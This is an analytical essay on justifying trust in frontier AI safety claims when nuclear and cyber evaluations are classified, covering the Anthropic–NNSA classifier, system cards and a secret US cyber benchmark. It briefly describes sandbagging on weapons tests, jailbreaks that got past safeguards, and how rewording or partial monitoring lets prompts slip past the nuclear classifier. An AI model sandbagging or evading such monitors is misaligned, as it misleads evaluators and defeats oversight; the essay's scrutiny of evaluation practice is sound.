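# Justifying confidence in the safety of frontier AI models when test results are secret

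## Secret test results and what would justify trusting them

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, test each one before release for abilities that could help someone do great harm. Outsiders can usually read the scores. But a few tests draw on government secrets about weapons or cyberattacks, and nobody may publish their questions or results. Officials, companies and users must still decide how far to rely on a safety claim when they may never see the evidence for it. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which stopped exploding warheads in 1992 and have since vouched for them by other means, also largely in secret.

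Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, promises that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document of test results released with the model in late 2025, Anthropic explained that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. It relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that runs the weapons laboratories. Anthropic does not publish the results. It does not see all of them either, because NNSA passes on "only high-level metrics and guidance". The public therefore has to rely on Anthropic's word about whether that model could have helped someone build a bomb, and Anthropic itself relies on the government's assessment.

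In the same document, Anthropic disclosed far more about its biology tests than about its nuclear weapons tests, for which it gave no figure. It had decided in advance to treat the biology result as an important signal if experts with the model's help scored more than twice as well at planning the reconstruction of a difficult virus as experts with only the internet. They scored 1.97 times as well. Participants had four days, compared with two in an earlier trial. With these details, readers can judge for themselves whether 1.97 is too close to the threshold.

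### Why the tests are secret

US law puts nuclear weapons information in a separate category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government removes it, and 42 U.S.C. § 2162 requires the government to determine from time to time which data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

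Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them. But according to the Wikipedia article *Restricted Data*, lawyers have read the Atomic Energy Act to mean that atomic energy information is "born classified", even if nobody in government produced it. If that reading holds, an unpublished design detail that a chatbot worked out would be secret as soon as it appeared on the screen, and so would the transcript of the test that elicited it. This helps explain why Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* calls evaluating these risks challenging for a private company acting alone.

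Even without the law, there would be a reason to keep the tests and their results secret. A good test of weapon-building knowledge has to ask about the steps where real attempts fail, so publishing the questions would reveal those steps. Publishing graded answers would be worse because the grades would show an attacker which answers are right. Biologists call such knowledge an information hazard. Anthropic tried to avoid creating any by using questions that the biosecurity group SecureBio had written about harmless organisms. This is a proxy test, an unclassified test that stands in for one that nobody can publish. Anthropic said it could not work out what score on harmless organisms would signal danger with harmful ones.

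Developers also keep some information secret. They protect a model's weights, the numbers it learnt in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its protections. They withhold full descriptions of their safeguards, which would help people get round them, and they keep users' conversations private. When Anthropic and NNSA built a filter for nuclear questions together, neither could share everything with the other. They checked the filter on artificial prompts to protect users' privacy, as FedScoop reported in *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. In *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, Anthropic described the hardest part of that work as bridging the gap between an agency that had to guard classified information and a company that had to guard user data.

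### What a safety claim has to contain

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. A safety claim is a statement that a model, used in a stated way, does not raise a stated risk above a stated level. It takes an argument to get from an evaluation result, such as "The model answered 40% of the questions correctly", to a safety claim, such as "The model is safe to release". In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) treat a number as part of a safety claim once the people reporting it use it to defend a release, to place a model below a threshold or to call a safeguard adequate.

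Older industries write the argument down in an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects the two. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers and health services have since adopted it. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved.

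The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard requires a claim to be a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property, with limits on the property's value, on the uncertainty, on the conditions and on how long the claim applies. "Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon" fails nearly all of these requirements because it leaves out how much help is meant, to whom, with which safeguards running and until which update. The standard also separates a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, from a sound one, which is valid and has true premises. A secret test result is a premise that most readers cannot check. The developer should still publish the rest of the argument so that readers can check whether the conclusion would follow if that premise were true.

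The phrase "justified confidence" reached American AI policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on the technology. In its 2021 final report, the Commission made justified confidence a condition for developing and fielding AI systems. The summary of the relevant chapter, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, credits the term to the 2019 edition of the same standard. Both texts say that the more people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds for confidence need to be. The Commission was thinking mainly of agencies that would run AI systems themselves and could demand to see how the systems performed. People without that power need a more precise definition, under which confidence in a claim is justified when it is no stronger than the evidence and argument available to the believer support.

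### Three claims under one word

"Safe" can mean that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards stop people from misusing it, or that it will not act harmfully of its own accord. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with tighter and looser safeguards. It contains a judgement on each kind of safety, and these judgements depend on secret information to very different degrees.

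Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Claims about a model's ability to help with nuclear weapons depend heavily on classified threat data, which is government information on weapons or attacks that only people with a security clearance may see. Without it, a tester cannot reliably tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. OpenAI faced this limit in its December 2024 system card for o1, where it concluded from unclassified tests that o1 could not meaningfully assist in developing nuclear or radiological weapons. It added that the assessment was "limited by what we can test" and that a comprehensive one would need the Department of Energy.

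Safeguards are easier to examine from outside. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) of critical severity. Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that in November 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, developed detailed plans for attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that the models' safeguards failed to prevent this. Anyone with an account and persistence can try to break a safeguard without a security clearance. Classified data matters mainly for deciding what a safeguard should block and for judging whether the material that got through would have worked.

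Testing whether a model will do harm unprompted requires little secret information about weapons. Researchers look for deception, sabotage or evasion of oversight, often in ordinary tasks. After incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made Anthropic less certain, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from such behavior to "low", up from "very low". Much of this evidence is also secret, but here the developer withholds it. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that Anthropic kept key sections of its risk report redacted when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

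These claims also depend on one another. A model that recognised a weapons test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, would appear to lack the ability. Keeping the questions classified doesn't prevent this. Anthropic found no sandbagging in its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, but a reader who accepts NNSA's verdict on what a model can do also accepts, usually without noticing, someone's judgement that the model was not sandbagging.

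### What secrecy takes away

Scientists guard against error by letting other people repeat their work. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in frontier AI, the more a claim matters, the less anyone can reproduce it. A developer may report that an outside red team, a group told to look for faults, found no worrying increase in weapons risk, but developers almost never publish the protocol or the reason for the threshold. Voluntary commitments do little to fix this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy half marks on replication because the company promised to release test material but did not require any third party to repeat the tests.

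Secrecy also hampers public criticism, as in the dispute over Anthropic's nuclear filter. In *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, dismissed the company's promise as "security theater." She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had nuclear secrets, the filter has nothing to protect. But a strong model might reconstruct some of those secrets from open physics and engineering. Who is right is a question of fact, and NNSA's test results are probably among the best evidence on it, but Khlaaf cannot see them and Anthropic cannot cite them in reply.

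The loss is greater still when the government assesses its own work. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets a classified standard for AI cyber ability and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement for having no outside validation.

Secrecy also weakens the penalty for being wrong. A scientist who publishes a bad result risks embarrassment when a rival finds the mistake, but rivals may never see a mistake in a secret test. Events could eventually expose it, but nobody wants to find out that way when nuclear weapons are involved. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell careful companies from careless ones. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) states that the company did not evaluate nuclear or radiological abilities and rated its models as generally low-risk,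 citing existing controls against proliferation. A reader who compares this card with the one for Claude Opus 4.5 will learn that Anthropic arranged a nuclear test and xAI did not, but will find no test result in either document.

### Who has grounds to believe

An NNSA official with a security clearance can read the questions, check the answers against what the government knows, and rerun the test. Anthropic, the developer, knows how it trained the model and how people use it, but relies on a summary for nuclear matters. The public knows only that a test took place. The same test can therefore justify high confidence at NNSA, moderate confidence at Anthropic, and very little among the public.

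A newspaper reader can still have grounds to trust secret test results. People are often right to rely on someone else's word. Hardly any airline passengers have read the test reports for their aircraft, but they have some reason to think that the inspectors are competent and that somebody would notice their mistakes. The equivalent for secret AI tests would be public facts about the testers and about whoever checks them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with deep access to confidential material provide this basis for trust. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The aim is to give justified confidence even to people who strongly distrust AI companies.

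Vishwarupe and colleagues set a stricter rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Evidence that a confidential panel can examine may support a strong but qualified claim. Evidence too sensitive even for such a panel may be included as context, but it cannot support a claim that a model is below a threshold. Their example is live testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This looks too pessimistic for the nuclear case, because many people in the United States are already allowed to see such material, including some outside the team that ran the test. The weapons laboratories have decades of experience with the separate question of whether these people can serve as a real check.

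### The weapons laboratories after 1992

Three laboratories look after the American warheads. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the design laboratories, are responsible for the nuclear parts. Sandia handles the non-nuclear components and can still test much of its work directly. Until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the designers could settle a disagreement about a warhead by exploding one. In 1995 President Clinton announced a replacement for testing, the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which combines computer simulation with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The National Academies explain in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) that because no perfect model of the nuclear parts exists, the laboratories also came to rely much more on formal review, including review of each other's work. They express their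 confidence partly through a calculation called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU.

In *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020), Victor Reis, the Energy Department official who designed the programme, describes how its yearly check began. The military thought it absurd to maintain nuclear weapons without testing them. Reis suggested that General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ask the laboratory directors in person whether they could do it. Shalikashvili did, and said that someone should ask them every year. US law now requires this annual assessment, which covers the safety, reliability and performance of each type of warhead. Directors who thought that the country had to resume testing would have to say so, even if this went against current policy, and Reis believed that this put the laboratories' scientific reputations at risk.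 Reis was not a neutral source, and he was speaking to Los Alamos's own magazine, but the mechanism he described is real. A named person has to answer a direct question in front of people with the clearance to challenge the answer.

Like the weapons laboratories, AI evaluators have to reason from partial tests because they can't run the decisive one, which would mean giving a model to a hostile group and seeing whether the group builds a bomb. But a general who relies on a warhead can ask for the classified assessment behind it, while Anthropic has to decide whether to release a model with only a summary of the findings on nuclear risk.

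## What AI companies have published about tests against classified nuclear data

The fullest public account of AI testing against nuclear secrets covers Anthropic's work with NNSA. The partnership formally began in February 2024, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. In April 2024, NNSA's experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could use it to develop nuclear weapons.

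The experts worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had ever run in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. A weapons expert's question, or a good answer to it, may contain a secret, and a secure environment lets the experts type what they like without passing any of it to the company. NNSA moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

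After a year of red-teaming, the two sides began building a classifier together, which they announced in August 2025. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into worrying and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Some numbers are available from this point on, but they measure how well the classifier works, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons.

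### A test that neither side saw in full

NNSA first drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build the classifier. To test the classifier, Anthropic needed conversations whose correct labels it already knew, and using real ones would have compromised its users' privacy. It therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop, some dangerous and some benign. It ran the classifier on these and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.

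The method works because NNSA experts can mark a prompt as dangerous without explaining which detail makes it so. Anthropic also never has to show the agency what a customer typed.

But the tests could miss a weakness in the classifier, because Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's list and the test prompts from NNSA's examples. If NNSA left a route to a weapon off the list because even naming it would reveal a secret, the classifier would probably not look for that route. Prompts drawn from the same source would probably not test for it either, so the score would stay high. NNSA could close this gap in the testing by trying the classifier on prompts it never showed to Anthropic, but Anthropic's account of the project describes no such trial. The account also doesn't make clear whether the published figures come from fresh prompts or from ones Anthropic had already used to improve the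 classifier. Reusing prompts would inflate the figures.

### What zero false alarms can prove

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and labelled the other 5.2% benign. It raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported the misses as false alarms and later ran a correction.

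Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but the numbers can be estimated from the three percentages it did publish. The classifier wrongly flagged no benign prompts, so all its errors were missed dangerous prompts. It missed 5.2% of the dangerous prompts, and its overall error rate was 3.8%, so dangerous prompts made up about 73% of the total (3.8 divided by 5.2). Out of 300 prompts, roughly 220 were dangerous and 80 benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the dangerous ones.

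None out of 80 sounds like never, but it leaves room for a fair number of mistakes. Say that the classifier wrongly flags a fraction p of benign conversations. It then gets any one of them right with probability 1 − p, and n of them in a row, if the errors are independent, with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5%:

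(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n trials without an error is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 80 benign prompts, the bound is 3/80, or a little under 4%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 27 harmless nuclear conversations would still have had about a 5% chance of passing this test without an error.

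Whether that matters depends on how rare dangerous conversations are. If 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects were dangerous (an invented figure, since Anthropic has not published a real one), the classifier would catch about 95 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, it would also flag about 37,000 harmless conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 390 flagged conversations to find each dangerous one. With a rate of 0.01%, it would flag only about 100 harmless conversations, and about half of the flagged conversations would be dangerous. Eighty benign prompts are too few to distinguish between these two rates. To show that the rate was below 0.01%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

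Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". Once in use, the classifier did flag harmless conversations when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons with Claude. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, provided the context needed to identify them as harmless. That is a sensible fix, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the problem, but it did not say how many false alarms there were.

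The 94.8% detection rate is also weaker evidence than it appears. The classifier missed about 11 of 220 prompts, so the true miss rate for prompts like these could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. Someone determined to get past the classifier will write different prompts and can reuse any wording that works. Anthropic's evidence from real use is that the classifier caught some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a reasonable blind test, except that the red-teamers were deliberately writing alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid.

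How many dangerous conversations the classifier catches also depends on how much traffic it monitors. Anthropic called it an experimental addition that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic", but did not disclose the percentage. If it monitored 10% of traffic, it would catch at most about one in ten dangerous conversations, however good it was at recognising them.

### Nuclear tests in the system cards

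Outsiders depend on the system cards to learn what the models themselves could do. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 has a single paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk, similar in substance to the later one for Opus 4.5. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has almost the same paragraph. Neither paragraph states that NNSA had tested that particular model, or that Anthropic had NNSA's verdict before release.

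The biology pages of the Opus 4.6 card give readers much more to question. In one trial, experts with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier decided to treat an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of rising ability. After talking to experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to be more helpful to meet it. People working with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds, so the change made no difference this time. Readers could still see the change and ask whether Anthropic's reasons were good, whereas the public would not know if anyone changed a threshold in the nuclear tests.

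Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4.6 fell short of its next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it defined as substantial help to a state programme with moderate resources. The threshold covers nuclear weapons, but all the test results Anthropic cited for this conclusion were about biology. It admitted to considerable doubt, and said "information access restrictions" were part of the reason it did not fully understand who the attackers might be, which abilities matter and how those abilities turn into real risk. Anthropic did not specify what it could not see, though classified threat data seems the most likely answer. OpenAI had made a similar admission about o1 in 2024.

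Cards sometimes mention a government test without giving any result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models, spent a week red-teaming Opus 4.6 with other government partners. They assessed whether it could give biology experts accurate protocols and workable ideas "in a national security context". The card's entry on this test contains no findings, although the entries before and after it do. Anthropic likewise wrote in the Opus 4 card that analyses by the British and American government institutes informed its view of chemical risks, but did not report what those analyses found. Such mentions lend a release decision some of the government's authority, but they are worth very little as evidence because they give the reader nothing to check.

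Anthropic's more recent cards give nuclear risk even less prominence. In February 2026 the company adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework behind its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that its first risk report under the new policy concentrated on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks. The new policy's weapons thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, according to Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and its table of contents has no heading for nuclear risk. Later that month, Anthropic again summarised only chemical and biological risks under weapons at the front of the card for Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as having strong safeguards for cybersecurity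 and biology. NNSA may well be testing as much as before, and the classifier may still be running, but the public now has even less information about them than the single paragraph of 2025 provided.

For o1, OpenAI instead published details of unclassified nuclear tests. Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear matters, screened by OpenAI for experience in industry and government, probed a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI also gave it 222 multiple-choice questions on subjects from reactor physics to weapons design, and another 87 that required expert and tacit knowledge. On the set of 222, the finished o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20%. These were proxy tests, and OpenAI acknowledged their limits, but outsiders could at least see how large they were and who had run them. By September 2026 OpenAI's emphasis had shifted to cybersecurity,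 which the US government now benchmarks in secret. OpenAI opened its card for GPT-6 Astra with that subject and reported that Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls Critical.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When a company gives one verdict on all four, readers may not know how thoroughly anyone examined the nuclear risk, even if the verdict is honest.

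### What a developer could disclose

Several groups now grade developers on what they publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only Anthropic, of seven companies compared, had reported an experiment measuring how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. In Anthropic's trial, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those using only the internet, a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic had decided that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, but it still found the result too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Because the figures are public, anyone can compare them with Anthropic's cautious conclusion.

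Other reviewers look at the documents more broadly. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores the company item by item, starting with how it acquires training data. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to see how far outsiders can verify the cards.

STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is probably the most useful standard to apply to a classified test. Under STREAM, developers should report how a test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability (elicitation), how the model and a human baseline performed, and how they interpreted the result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied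 it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on example test questions and the exact conditions of elicitation.

A classified test could never supply the example questions. Most of the other items do not depend on secrets at all, and developers have already published them for neighbouring tests:

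| Item | NNSA's tests of Claude | A published counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the pilot; no later model named | Opus 4.6 biology trials: an earlier version of the model, without safeguards |
| Safeguards during the test | Not public | o1 nuclear probing: no training to refuse |
| Testers | NNSA staff, number not public | o1 nuclear probing: nine screened experts |
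| Size | Not public | o1 nuclear questions: 222 and 87 |
| Threshold | Not public | Opus 4.6 virus protocol: fewer than 1.8 critical failures |
| Result | Not public | Opus 4.6 virus protocol: 6.6 critical failures |

The first four items seem unlikely to help anyone build a bomb, as do the date of the test, the hours experts spent on it and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. How far the graders agreed would also be worth publishing. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two gave it a 3, meaning it was on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. An average of 2 would have hidden this disagreement, and Anthropic may receive nothing more detailed than an average from NNSA.

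Thresholds and results are harder to disclose safely. A score for each step of building a weapon would show an attacker where the model is strong, so it should stay secret. A statement that a model fell below a threshold reveals much less, but it is useful only if readers have some idea what the threshold means. Even in biology, readers often lack that understanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not crossed the upper biological threshold, but complained that nobody could tell what higher score would have crossed it.

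If a developer publishes only the results that fall below the threshold, readers will also soon infer that any withheld result did not. Developers and NNSA would have to agree in advance which items to publish for every model, whatever the outcome, and which to withhold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already includes a section on the scope of its redactions, and a similar explanation for the nuclear tests would take little effort. An evaluator embedded in the company could then confirm that the published summary matched what NNSA had sent.

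The industry is more cautious about publishing. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body with which Anthropic planned to share its approach to the classifier, has a nuclear workstream that aims to build a shared understanding of threats, evaluations and safeguards. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says the group will release materials only after careful expert review, because publications on this subject may create "information and attention hazards". An attention hazard is the danger of pointing attackers towards an idea they might otherwise overlook. This is a good reason to withhold a description of an attack, but a poor reason to withhold the number of people who ran a test.

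### Is the threat real?

All these tests assume that a chatbot could be of real help to someone who wants a nuclear weapon, and not all experts accept this. Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objected that a model without nuclear secrets in its training data has none to give away, Matthew Gault reported in October 2025. If Khlaaf is right, this is a problem for the tests as well as for the classifier, because NNSA's experts would have found little in Claude whatever they asked. A clean result would then be no evidence that they had asked the right questions, and the same questions might miss something in a later model that had learnt more.

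History gives some reason to doubt that designing a nuclear weapon requires classified information. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed one on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. If a student who called himself below average could get that far from public sources, a model trained on most of the public literature might get further. But Phillips had only a design. A working bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply.

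So the disagreement is largely about how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge. Anthropic has discussed this question openly for biology, where it remains unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theory, but the nuclear paragraph in its cards doesn't address it. Anthropic's answer to sceptics, in effect, is that models keep improving and having defences ready is wise. When it announced the classifier, Anthropic wrote that nuclear conversations were rare but high-stakes. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, had earlier told Axios that testing whether AI could produce outputs with nuclear or radiological risks was a national security imperative. These are good reasons to test, but they are not evidence that the tests found anything.

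The objection about materials also applies less to some other threats. Frontier Model Forum gives the example of attackers who target a facility that processes nuclear or radiological material, and so would not need to make any. A classifier built around weapons development might miss such a plan. OpenAI's questions for o1 did cover the theft of radioactive material and dirty bombs, which scatter it with ordinary explosives. Anthropic could say publicly which of these threats NNSA's list covers without revealing any of its indicators.

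## The United States government's classified benchmarking of AI models

NNSA tests Claude for nuclear knowledge under an arrangement with one company, but the US government has also set up a hacking test for AI models in general. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 of the order created a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which essentially means how good they are at hacking. Most of what outsiders know about the benchmark comes from that section, which is about 300 words long.

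### What the order provides

The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to build the benchmark. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The departments had to consult the president's science adviser, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The order does not mention CAISI, the part of NIST that has had agreements since 2024 to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

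The order's sentence on who decides which models are covered is poorly drafted. The departments are to "determine the threshold" at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, but the director of the NSA is to make "such a determination" in consultation with other officials. On a strict reading, the director is responsible for the threshold, and it is unclear who applies it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as giving the director both tasks, which is probably the intended meaning, since the order names nobody else.

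The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "trusted partners". The developer can also help choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. News reports often describe the 30 days as the period before release, but the public may have to wait longer because the order doesn't specify how long the partners' early access lasts.

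Nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, so developers may decline to take part. But Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, says in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that they "can't decline the label". The NSA can hardly test an unreleased model that its developer withholds, so an unwanted label is mainly a risk after release. The developer might not learn its model's score, because the government shares assessments only "as appropriate".

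How voluntary the rest of the scheme is depends on what happens to companies that refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and any developer deciding whether to cooperate will know this. It also identifies possible gaps in a voluntary scheme: major developers might stay out, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

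The benchmark also covers only one kind of danger. Section 3 does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or what a model might do of its own accord.

### What the government has disclosed since

CAISI had been the main public source of government test results. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The officials were reacting to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already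 doing.

CAISI still published some results after the halt. Later in the summer, it released cyber results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It reported that Kimi K3 outperformed the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, and it showed on how many tasks each model had reached each milestone towards a working exploit, a method of taking advantage of a software flaw. But in August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had already objected in June. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing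 Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) announced a letter in which he asked for the reports to resume, arguing that good published research helps American developers.

The administration finished the framework on time, at the start of August, but did not publish it. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework, and many people had expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that just because things were unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Fortune (2026), called the decision "baffling" and objected to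 "secret, voluntary rules".

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written on the organisation's behalf, explains that it also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. The White House science office soon produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes images of the first twenty, which are mostly covered by grey boxes. Marcus could learn little from them except that the president's science adviser and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussion.

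The second response, on 30 October, was a complete refusal, but a more informative one. The Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for four of the agencies and offices involved, withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It had to supply an index describing each of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

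| Records | Dates (2026) | What the government called them | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 pages) | 31 July | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | National security; cybersecurity information-sharing law; internal deliberation |
| 1 (7 pages) | 24 May | Draft executive order, including discussion of legal authority | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 (46 pages) | 25 June to 17 September | Messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model | National security; cybersecurity information-sharing law; confidential business information |

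Officials were clearing partners for early access to a covered model by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Either they already had a working threshold or they were using the label "covered model" without one. The partners' names came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence, so the companies evidently had a large part in choosing who got early access.

The government's account of the framework also changed. In August an official described it as an unclassified document that the White House preferred not to circulate. By October the government claimed that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the document in between, or the August remark may have been careless. The government refused disclosure despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to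 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government's grounds for refusing were valid.

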